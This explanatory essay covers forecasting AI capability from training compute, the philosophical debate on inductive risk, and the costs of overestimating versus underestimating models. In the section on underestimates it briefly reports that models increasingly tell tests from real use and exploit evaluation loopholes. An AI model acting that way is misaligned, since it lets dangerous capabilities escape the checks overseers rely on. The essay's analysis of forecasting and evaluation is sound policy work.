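# Inductive risk and unequal error costs in forecasting AI capability from compute

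## Predicting what an AI model can do from its training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers, forecasters and regulators use it to predict what a model will be able to do, mainly because they can know it earlier than almost anything else about the model. The prediction may overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities, and these two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Overestimating a harmless model can lead to needless safeguards that waste money and time, while underestimating a dangerous one can leave it without safeguards that would stop somebody from doing serious damage. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In forecasts of AI capability, the difference in harm between the two mistakes could affect what the forecaster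 believes, what number the forecaster reports, what a developer or regulator then does, or the level at which a rule begins to apply.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 operations. Before the run starts, when there is no model to test, someone has to decide how tightly to guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are most of what a thief would need to run the model), whom to notify, and which tests to prepare. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) count starting a large training run among the few high-stakes decisions in which a company necessarily accepts some level of risk. Waiting for test results before taking any precautions is also a decision to accept risk, because the weights may leak in the meantime.

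### From compute to loss

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while a processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these processors for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks. Real runs take longer because processors seldom operate at full speed.

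A developer can estimate total training compute before the run from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a standard language model, the rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies have good reason to get this estimate right because the hardware is expensive, as Heim and Koessler point out. In 2024 they put the cost of renting it for a 10^26 FLOP run at roughly $70 million.

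More training compute most directly lowers a model's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The loss is the average, over text the model has not seen, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent, and describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

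The text for this test has to be new to the model, or the score would partly reflect memorization. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The score also depends on which text a developer chooses and how it splits that text into tokens, which is why *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) warns that scores from different model families are hard to compare. Two companies' models may be similarly strong even if one has a loss of 0.24 and the other 0.76.

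A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to training compute, model size or data. In its simplest form, with compute C alone,

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because even an ideal predictor could not be certain of the next word. The second term is the part that more compute does reduce. The constant A sets its size and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. As an illustration with invented values, let E = 1.5, A = 79.2 and α = 0.1:

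| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 10^23 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 10^24 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 6.1 |
| 10^25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| 10^26 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 5.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so halving that part takes about a thousand times the compute. A developer with results up to 10^24 FLOP could fit the three constants to those runs and predict a loss of 1.70 for a run a hundred times larger. This is a scaling extrapolation, a forecast that extends the fitted relation to a level of compute nobody has yet tried.

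The constants are specific to one recipe of model design, training method and data. Algorithmic progress improves the recipe, so the same compute yields a lower loss. The simplest way to write this is to replace C with g × C, where g is the gain in efficiency over the old recipe. If g is 10, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches the loss of 1.70 that used to take 10^26. A forecaster who keeps using the old curve will underestimate the new model, even though the curve described the old models well.

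### From loss to capability, and from capability to risk

People outside a laboratory want to know whether a model can write working software or help someone attack a power grid, not whether its loss is 1.70. Forecasters therefore need two more steps, from loss to capability and from capability to risk. In Heim and Koessler's account, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. All three correlations are imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

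A little arithmetic shows how quickly such a chain weakens. Suppose that the three correlations are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, that the relations are linear, and that each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then the product of the three, or 0.38, and compute accounts for only about 14% of the variation in risk. The figures are again invented, but the descending order is deliberate, for each link is looser than the last, at least for a developer who extends a recipe of its own. (Between developers, or over several years, algorithmic progress can make even the first link quite loose.)

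The link from loss to capability is looser than the link from compute to loss, partly because of what people count as a capability. Loss is an average over millions of tokens and tends to fall smoothly, while many useful tasks are all or nothing. If a task requires twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Modest, steady improvement on each step therefore produces something close to a jump in the success rate, and a forecaster who sees only the average loss can't easily tell where on that curve a given task lies. Heim and Koessler also mention inverse scaling, where larger models did worse on certain tasks, although for some of these the usual relation returned with further scaling. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff,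 quotes a speaker who considers the test loss predictable but says the intelligence that comes with it arrives in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

The other reason is post-training, which is everything a developer does to improve the model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, even though models learn to solve science problems and write code during it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The effect also grows as techniques improve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*,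 Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ivanov fitted these scores to the models' release dates and the perplexity of their pretrained versions. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

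Post-training complicates the definition of training compute too. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe that stage and fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. Others include both stages, so two figures for the same model may differ simply because they count different stages.

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Much of that depends on factors outside the model, including how many people are willing and able to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack or a failure. The same model could pose a minor risk in one year and a serious one in another without any change to its weights, so even an accurate forecast of its capabilities would not be enough to predict its risk.

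### Overestimates and underestimates

Four OpenAI models provide one example of overestimated capability and one of underestimated capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives their figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
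| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 owe their higher scores largely to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who knew only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and drew a straight line through them to predict o3's score from its loss, would predict about 128. The actual score is 149, about 21 points higher. A second forecaster, who knew o3's score and assumed that a lower loss brings at least as much capability, would expect GPT-4.5 to score at least 149. It scored 137, so this forecast would be at least 12 points too high. Both forecasters had the exact loss, so their errors came entirely from predicting capability from loss. A forecaster who started from compute could also make an error in predicting the loss.

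Once a rule depends on the measure, such mistakes affect which models the rule covers. Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model that scores 145 or more but, lacking the scores in advance, covers every model with a loss below 0.89. The rule then includes GPT-4.5, a false positive (over-inclusion), and leaves out o3, a false negative (under-inclusion). 机器之心 reports that Kaplan uses this pair to argue against a limit on loss alone, because it would stop the weaker model and let the stronger one pass.

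A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a law or company policy imposes duties. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms and added that a rule with 10^26 FLOP as its only criterion could miss quite capable models. In a comment under backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that McCandlish's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than that.

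A forecast error causes an error under the rule only when it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If a regulator is concerned with models that score above 145, it makes no difference whether a forecaster predicts 160 or 190, but a three-point error matters if it moves a model from 144 to 147. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. When compute is the only measure, moving the threshold to reduce one of these errors will generally increase the other.

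### Three meanings of confidence

People discussing these forecasts often ask how confident to be in the extrapolation. The question is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement about unequal error costs depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

Confidence can mean a probability. A forecaster might extend a scaling relation to a planned training run and conclude that the finished model has a 10% chance of being able to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. One can check many such forecasts together, since about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

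It can also mean a willingness to assert. The same forecaster must decide whether to tell a regulator in a report that the model will lack this capability. A probability can be higher or lower, but the forecaster must either include this statement or leave it out. At a probability of 90%, some forecasters would include it and others would not, and the choice may depend on who will read the report and what they are likely to do next.

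Confidence can also mean a willingness to act. A developer who accepts that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability may still guard the weights as though it did, because the burden of guarding them is small compared with the harm from a theft. The developer can do this without believing, or telling anyone, that the model is dangerous.

The difference between these meanings matters when circumstances change. If a smaller model does unexpectedly well on a biology test, that result is evidence that may properly change the probability, the assertion and the action. If the developer instead learns that a theft would do twice the damage, it has more reason to guard the weights, but the probability that the model has the capability stays at 10%. The philosophical argument about inductive risk begins with the less obvious question of whether this news should also affect what the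 forecaster is prepared to assert.

The distinction also matters for numerical forecasts. A careful forecaster has a predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose its middle value is 150 on the capability index, with a 5% chance of more than 165. If the forecaster reports only "165", a reader cannot tell whether this is what the forecaster expects or a cautious figure for planning, and may well add a further margin.

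Pachocki and Kaplan both regard pretraining loss as informative about how strong a model will be, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, in part because, as 机器之心 summarises the argument, a company under such a limit could make its measured loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. This objection applies only when someone proposes to act on the loss figure, so it does not weaken the forecast itself.

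## Why the cost of a mistake bears on how much evidence is enough

A forecaster who gives a planned model a 90% chance of lacking a dangerous capability needs a standard for deciding whether 90% is enough to tell a regulator that the model will lack it. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk and still disagree about it.

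The argument from inductive risk is directed against the value-free ideal, the view that moral, political and economic values should not influence scientific conclusions. Dressel's *Inductive risk* states the ideal as a norm that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value judgments in choices that are genuinely scientific. Epistemic values, such as reliability, serve the search for truth. Non-epistemic values include public health and profit. Defenders of the ideal usually accept that moral values should affect which problems scientists study, how they treat experimental subjects, and how the results are used, but they want to keep such values out of the reasoning from evidence to conclusions.

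### From uncertain evidence to a standard

People who thought that science involves value judgments used to point out that someone has to decide to do science at all, that scientists choose some problems over others, and that they have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner found these points weak. A defender of the ideal could answer that such choices come before the scientific work begins, and that prejudice is a fault for scientists to correct. His own argument concerns a step inside the work:

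1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Suppose a factory's tests on samples give each hypothesis a probability of 99%. Most people would ship the buckles, since a mistake would mean some returned belts. Few would ship the drug, because a 1% chance of poisoning the customers is far too high. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ.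 Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought it was high enough.

Statistical tests make this choice explicit. Before testing whether a drug works, a scientist picks a significance level, the chance of finding an effect when there is none. At a level of 5%, an ineffective drug will pass about one test in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels, with the caveat that there is nothing sacred about them.

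Rudner credited earlier versions of the argument to C. West Churchman and others, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces the debate back to Churchman's work of 1948. The name came later, from Carl Hempel, who wrote in *Science and Human Values* (1960) that accepting a law on incomplete evidence carries an "inductive risk" that the law will not hold in full. (Philosophers usually cite a revised reprint of 1965.)

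Hempel separated two kinds of rules. Rules of confirmation determine how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, and value judgments have no place in them. If a scientist argued that a radiation belt surrounds the earth, and listed "it is good to ascertain the truth" alongside the rocket data, colleagues would dismiss that item as irrelevant. Rules of acceptance determine how much support is enough. Any such rule will sometimes lead scientists to accept a falsehood or reject a truth, so nobody can call a rule adequate without deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. For the forecast that a model will lack dangerous capability X, the four outcomes are:

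| | The model lacks X | The model has X |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster accepts the forecast | Correct | Underestimate |
| Forecaster rejects the forecast | Overestimate | Correct |

Rejecting the forecast that the model will not have X has to mean refusing to count on the absence of X, because asserting that the model will have X would be absurd when the probability of X is 10%. A forecaster who requires more evidence before saying "will not" therefore says less about the model, and has no more reason than before to say that it will be dangerous.

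Hempel was less sure how to value the outcomes in pure research, where nobody plans to use the result. He thought the standard there should reflect the aim of science, which he loosely described as an increasingly reliable, extensive and systematic body of information about the world. Forecasts of AI capability are seldom pure research, since companies and regulators usually want them to help make decisions.

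### Choices made before any conclusion

Rudner and Hempel wrote about the risk of error when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argues that the same risk arises much earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify an ambiguous observation or adopt a background assumption. Any of these choices can be wrong, and the error may harm someone.

Douglas's examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists dose rats for two years and compare their tumors with those of undosed rats. Because undosed rats also develop cancer, the toxicologists need a significance level to decide whether a difference is real. If they choose a strict level, they will miss more real effects, and regulators may leave the public exposed. With a lax level, they will raise more false alarms, and industry may pay for needless controls. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error,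 but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for one study with 200 rats.

The toxicologists then have to decide what counts as a tumor. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential dioxin study in 1978, and other pathologists later re-read its slides of female rats' livers, once in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. These are the numbers of rats in which they found liver tumors, at each daily dose of dioxin in nanograms per kilogram of body weight:

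| Daily dose | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumors than undosed rats, but the readings differed on how many more. At a dose of 10 nanograms, the 1980 count of rats with tumors was three times the 1990 count from the same slides. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading also disagreed with one another, so they settled the classification by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after their lower count.

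A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, while one who treats them all as cancer will raise false alarms. Hiding the doses from pathologists normally helps by spreading their errors more evenly across dosed and undosed rats. Here they could often tell which rats had received the higher doses, because those doses also visibly damaged the liver, so they could foresee which way a doubtful call would push the result. An official who later received only the totals could not correct for those calls. AI forecasters face similar choices when they test small models to predict a large one. They must decide, for example, whether a half-useful answer about a virus counts as a success.

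If consequences may influence even how scientists read a slide, there has to be a safeguard against scientists seeing whatever they would like to see. To provide one, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In an indirect role, values help decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. In a direct role, which Douglas rules out, a scientist would believe a claim because it would be good if it were true. In her 2009 book, quoted in Magnus's *The scope of inductive risk* (2021), she writes that values in their proper role "act to weight the uncertainty about the claim".

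Magnus adds that the two roles involve different values. The cost of believing something falsely is separate from the cost of its being true. Having cancer is bad, but someone who has it is better off believing so. Similarly, a company might lose a great deal of money if its new model had capability X, because it would have to delay the release. That loss would come from the model having X, so it gives the company no reason to doubt that it does. But if the company wrongly announced that the model lacked X, people might be hurt. That harm would come from the mistaken announcement, so it can be a reason to demand more evidence first. The rule is clear enough in principle, but an outsider who watches a pathologist call a growth benign can't easily tell which kind of cost the pathologist had in mind.

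### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that scientists who accepted hypotheses would have to make value judgments. He concludes that they should not accept hypotheses at all, because no standard of acceptance could suit everyone who uses the result. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample of polio vaccine and must decide whether to accept that the whole lot is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. If the standard is strict enough for the child, the vet may have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey, but a standard that suits the vet would put the child at too much risk. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the lot is safe, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use it.

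The problem is worse when the users of a forecast fear opposite mistakes. Suppose a health agency is deciding whether to prepare safeguards against a model that may have expert-level skill in virology, and a vaccine company is deciding whether to plan its research around the model's help. The agency suffers most if the forecaster underestimates the model, while the company suffers most if the forecaster overestimates it. A forecaster who leans toward caution for one misleads the other, but both can use an estimate that the model has a 10% chance of having the skill.

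Jeffrey also shows that people can act sensibly without accepting any hypothesis. Suppose a skater thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will hold, and that an afternoon's skating would be as good as falling in would be bad. Counting each as one unit, the expected value of skating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the skater should go. If falling in were ten times as bad, the expected value would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and the skater should stay off the ice. The skater can make either decision without accepting that the ice will hold.

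Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting a second hypothesis, that its probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept this second hypothesis either. His answer makes sense for a person's own beliefs, since someone may be willing to bet at nine to one against X without first accepting a statement about probabilities. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's argument among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He conceded others too, including that textbooks present Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws, without giving them a probability.

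Rudner's reply is more convincing for published figures. A forecaster who writes "10%" in a report has made a claim, and evidence from a few smaller models will rarely show that 10% is right and 15% wrong. Still, reporting probabilities makes the problem smaller, because choosing between 10% and 15% usually matters much less than choosing between "will" and "will not".

Scientists who advise governments may not have even that freedom. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion for their case. Steele broadens Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and completes his reply about probabilities by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose a regulator's form offers three boxes: "unlikely" (below 10%), "possible" (10% to 50%) and "likely" (above 50%). The forecaster's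 best estimate is 9%, but reasonable methods give anything from 5% to 15%. Neither "unlikely" nor "possible" covers that whole range, so the forecaster has to consider which would mislead the regulator more harmfully. A form that allowed a range would help, though someone would still have to decide how wide to make it.

A forecaster can also avoid the problem by weakening the claim. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, count Gregor Betz among the critics who deny that scientists must accept hypotheses without qualification. Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can spell out their uncertainties and assumptions until the resulting claim is beyond reasonable doubt. For example, a forecaster might write that a model will lack X if it follows the trend of the last three models and if post-training improves no faster than before. The forecaster can be nearly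 certain of that conditional statement even when unsure of the model's abilities, and it shows the regulator which assumptions to check.

Critics of this approach reply that a claim hedged enough to be certain is often less useful. A forecaster can be sure that a new model will score between 50 and 300 on a capability index whose best models score about 150, but nobody could plan with that range. A regulator who must act next month will have to guess how likely the assumptions are, probably with less knowledge than the forecaster has. Hedging therefore works only while the claim is still useful to the reader, and beyond that point it leaves the uncertain judgment to someone else.

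### Keeping practical stakes out of acceptance

One can also defend the value-free ideal while holding that scientists accept hypotheses. Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, denies that accepting a hypothesis amounts to acting on it for some purpose, and offers an interpretation of statistical tests that doesn't require this. As Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi's 1960 reply to Rudner granted that scientists need some minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but denied that their own values and preferences have to set it. In Levi's view, scientists can take the minimum from the shared canons of inference and, once committed to those canons, need no further value judgments.

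Audi applies this to Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, while believing that the evidence only just justifies this, and still refuse to put the drug into general use. In a life-or-death emergency, the same scientist might take it. A researcher could likewise accept that a planned model will lack capability X and still advise the company to guard the model's weights. Audi objects that Rudner conflates how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis with whether the hypothesis is acceptable. Judging acceptability does require a standard, but Rudner gives no reason to think the standard must be moral.

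A fixed minimum probability for accepting hypotheses has a well-known problem, which Audi illustrates with a lottery. Suppose a scientist accepts every hypothesis that is at least 99.9% probable. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the scientist would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. A regulator could face a similar problem with 1,000 models, each of which independently has a 99.9% chance of lacking X. The regulator would accept, for each model, that it lacks X, although the chance that at least one has X would be about 63%. Acceptance is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much protection the whole group needs.

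Douglas objects more generally to leaving practical consequences to others. People treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists can often foresee the harm that a mistaken statement would do. She thinks they are as responsible for that harm as anyone else would be. Her argument is strong for public statements but weaker for private conclusions. Levi's distinction may well describe correctly what a researcher believes at the end of an experiment, but it is less useful to someone who is drafting a report for a regulator and knows that "the model will lack X" will lead the regulator to relax.

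Uygun Tunç and Tunç have a broader objection to Rudner and Douglas. They take the argument from inductive risk to depend on two claims: that science's own standards cannot settle how much evidence is enough, and that social values may legitimately settle it. They reject both. Any scientific conclusion might be wrong, but they argue that this alone does not show that scientists need social values to reach one. Scientists can avoid one kind of arbitrariness by fixing a standard before they see the results. A significance test helps to show whether a difference in the data is real, but scientists accept a theory only after they have used several methods to rule out other explanations.

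They also think that social values would do harm, because people find it harder to reach rational agreement about values than about evidence, and a scientist who relied on values might close a debate too early or slip into wishful thinking. They doubt that Douglas can separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of values. They also argue that moral considerations will not help settle a question that the evidence leaves open.

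Fallibility alone does not establish Rudner's conclusion, which also depends on his claim that the seriousness of a mistake helps to set the standard of evidence. Fixing a standard in advance does not show whether it should be 95% or 99.9%, and that choice may have been made long ago. Magnus describes a student who uses the 5% significance level because of training, unaware of the trade-off behind it. The student makes no value judgment, but whoever established the convention did, and it still affects what people conclude. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for this effect. A convention that works well in journals, where a false discovery may waste some colleagues' time, could be badly wrong for a forecast on which somebody's safety depends.

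Uygun Tunç and Tunç also accept that a narrower version of the argument may matter for policy advice and possibly for science done in a hurry. This version applies only to conclusions that have foreseeable practical effects, when waiting for more evidence would be undesirable. They maintain that even then, judging the evidence and deciding what to do remain separate. A capability forecast that a regulator needs before a training run starts is policy advice, and it is often hurried as well.

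### When the stakes affect knowledge

Epistemologists have a similar dispute about pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. In a standard example, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it hardly matters when she deposits her check, she seems to know that the bank will open this Saturday. If she will face an enormous fine unless she deposits it that morning, the same memory no longer seems good enough, and she ought to make sure. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment conclude that she knows in the first case but not in the second. Their opponents think that only factors connected with the truth of a belief can affect whether it is knowledge. They might say that Hannah knows in both cases but should still check in the second because so much depends on it.

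Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat the argument from inductive risk as the scientific counterpart of this view. But Rudner is concerned with what scientists should accept, while Hannah's case is about what a person knows.

Neither is a reason to change one's credence, the degree of belief expressed as a probability. The fine does not make Hannah's bank any more likely to be closed. If she was rightly 95% confident that it would open, she should still be 95% confident. The dispute is about whether 95% is enough for knowledge when so much depends on being right.

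### One sentence about a 10^26 FLOP model

Consider the sentence "a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will not have dangerous capability X". Suppose that a forecaster gives it a probability of 90%, and then learns that misuse of X would do ten times as much harm as anyone had thought. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the model. On each of these views, the news may change the following:

| View | Probability | Assertion | Action |
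|---|---|---|---|
| Rudner | No change, but accepting the figure of 90% takes better evidence | Needs more evidence | May change |
| Douglas | No change on the same evidence, but scientists may treat doubtful data differently | Needs more evidence | May change |
| Jeffrey | No change | The forecaster reports 90% and accepts nothing | May change, separately for each user |
| Steele | No change | An adviser may have to choose different wording | May change |
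| Betz | No change | The forecaster hedges until no reasonable doubt remains, whatever the stakes | May change |
| Levi | No change | No change in what the scientist accepts | May change |
| Uygun Tunç and Tunç | No change | No change in the scientific conclusion | May change |
| Pragmatic encroachment | No change | The forecaster may no longer know that the sentence is true | May change |

Most of the disagreement is about what to assert. Suppose forecasters used to require a probability of 85% before asserting a sentence of this kind. After the news, a follower of Rudner might require 99% and leave the sentence out of the report. A follower of Levi who considers 85% the proper scientific standard would keep it. A follower of Jeffrey would have written "90%" from the start and would see no reason to change it. A regulator would therefore receive three different reports from people who agree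 about the model.

The sentence also covers every model that anyone trains with that much compute, including later ones with better algorithms and post-training, so evidence about this year's methods supports only part of it. Jeffrey thought general hypotheses were the least suitable for acceptance, because people use them in so many decisions where mistakes have different consequences. A forecaster can reduce this problem by naming a particular model and a date.

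On all of these views, the news about harm is not evidence about the model, so the probability should stay at 90%. Douglas allows the consequences of error to influence how scientists handle a doubtful observation, but even she does not treat the harm as a reason to believe that the model has X.

All of them also allow the news to change what people do, such as how closely a company guards a model's weights. Formal models of the cutoff, or a rule such as the precautionary principle, are needed to decide how much the costs of error should affect the decision, because the philosophical dispute does not settle this.

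Because forecasters follow different standards, a regulator who is told only that a model lacks capability X can't tell how much risk remains. One forecaster may say this at 85% confidence, which leaves a 15% chance that the model has X, while another may say it only at 99.9%, which leaves a 0.1% chance. If the forecaster states the standard, the regulator knows the largest chance of error the forecaster would accept. Stating the probability is more useful, because the regulator can then weigh it against the costs of wrongly concluding that the model has X and of wrongly concluding that it lacks X.

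## What overestimates and underestimates of capability cost

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on who relies on it and how they act on it. The table shows what each of the four possible outcomes of a forecast means for a regulator choosing which models to examine, a developer choosing safeguards before training starts, and an investor deciding whether to pay for a data center. For the regulator and the developer, the capability being forecast is giving a novice useful help with a biological weapon. For the investor, it is doing office work well enough for companies to pay for it.

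| | Regulator | Developer | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and present | Examines a dangerous model | Guards a model that thieves could misuse | Has customers for the data center |
| Predicted but absent (overestimate) | Spends staff time on a harmless model, whose developer does needless paperwork | Pays for needless security and may release the model late | Owns a data center that stands partly empty |
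| Not predicted but present (underestimate) | Leaves a dangerous model unexamined | Leaves dangerous weights easy to steal | Loses customers to rivals who built more |
| Not predicted and absent | Leaves a harmless model alone | Saves money on security | Keeps the money for something else |

Correct decisions cost money too, so a fair comparison of mistakes subtracts what the right decision would have cost in the same circumstances. The cost ratio is the extra cost of an underestimate divided by the extra cost of an overestimate. Underestimates are worse if the ratio is above 1.

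Suppose, using invented figures, that strong security costs a developer $20 million, and that without it thieves would do an average of $500 million of harm with a dangerous model. An underestimate then costs $480 million more than the right decision and an overestimate costs $20 million more, a ratio of 24. Suppose also that the investor would make $3 billion from the data center if the capability arrives and lose $6 billion if it does not. The investor's ratio is 0.5, so an overestimate costs the investor twice as much as an underestimate.

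The developer's ratio is 24 only if it includes the harm to everyone. If the company would bear 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, an underestimate costs it $25 million but saves it $20 million on security, for a net loss of $5 million. Its private ratio is then 0.25. A company that considers only its own costs may therefore lean toward underestimates, even when the public would much prefer it to lean toward overestimates.

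Investors can make either mistake on a large scale. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data center investments, in effect a bet that computing power will stay important. They think progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

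Whether overestimating or underestimating a capability is worse can also depend on how the capability is used. A hospital that relies on a model to catch dangerous prescriptions will harm patients if it overestimates the model. Overestimation is also dangerous for a developer that relies on its model to find holes in its own security, but the same developer has more to fear from underestimating the model's ability to attack other people's computers.

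### What an underestimate leaves undone

When a forecaster underestimates a dangerous model, the immediate harm is that nobody prepares safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that had confidently predicted that its model would lack this capability would have had less reason to prepare safeguards, and perhaps less reason to test so thoroughly.

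Later tests may not correct the forecast. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. If the forecast also exempts the model from a rule, outsiders may never examine it. An overestimate tends to come to light when the regulator examines the model and finds little, but an underestimate can go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. A run of uneventful releases offers limited reassurance. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) illustrate why in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the one on which it exploded. They list those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

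Some of the harm is also hard to undo. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it within hours. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend a stricter limit for models whose developers intend to publish the weights, perhaps halfway to the skill of a human expert. They also warn against judging each new open model only by how much it adds to the danger from existing ones, because many small additions could produce a large total and nobody could recall the models.

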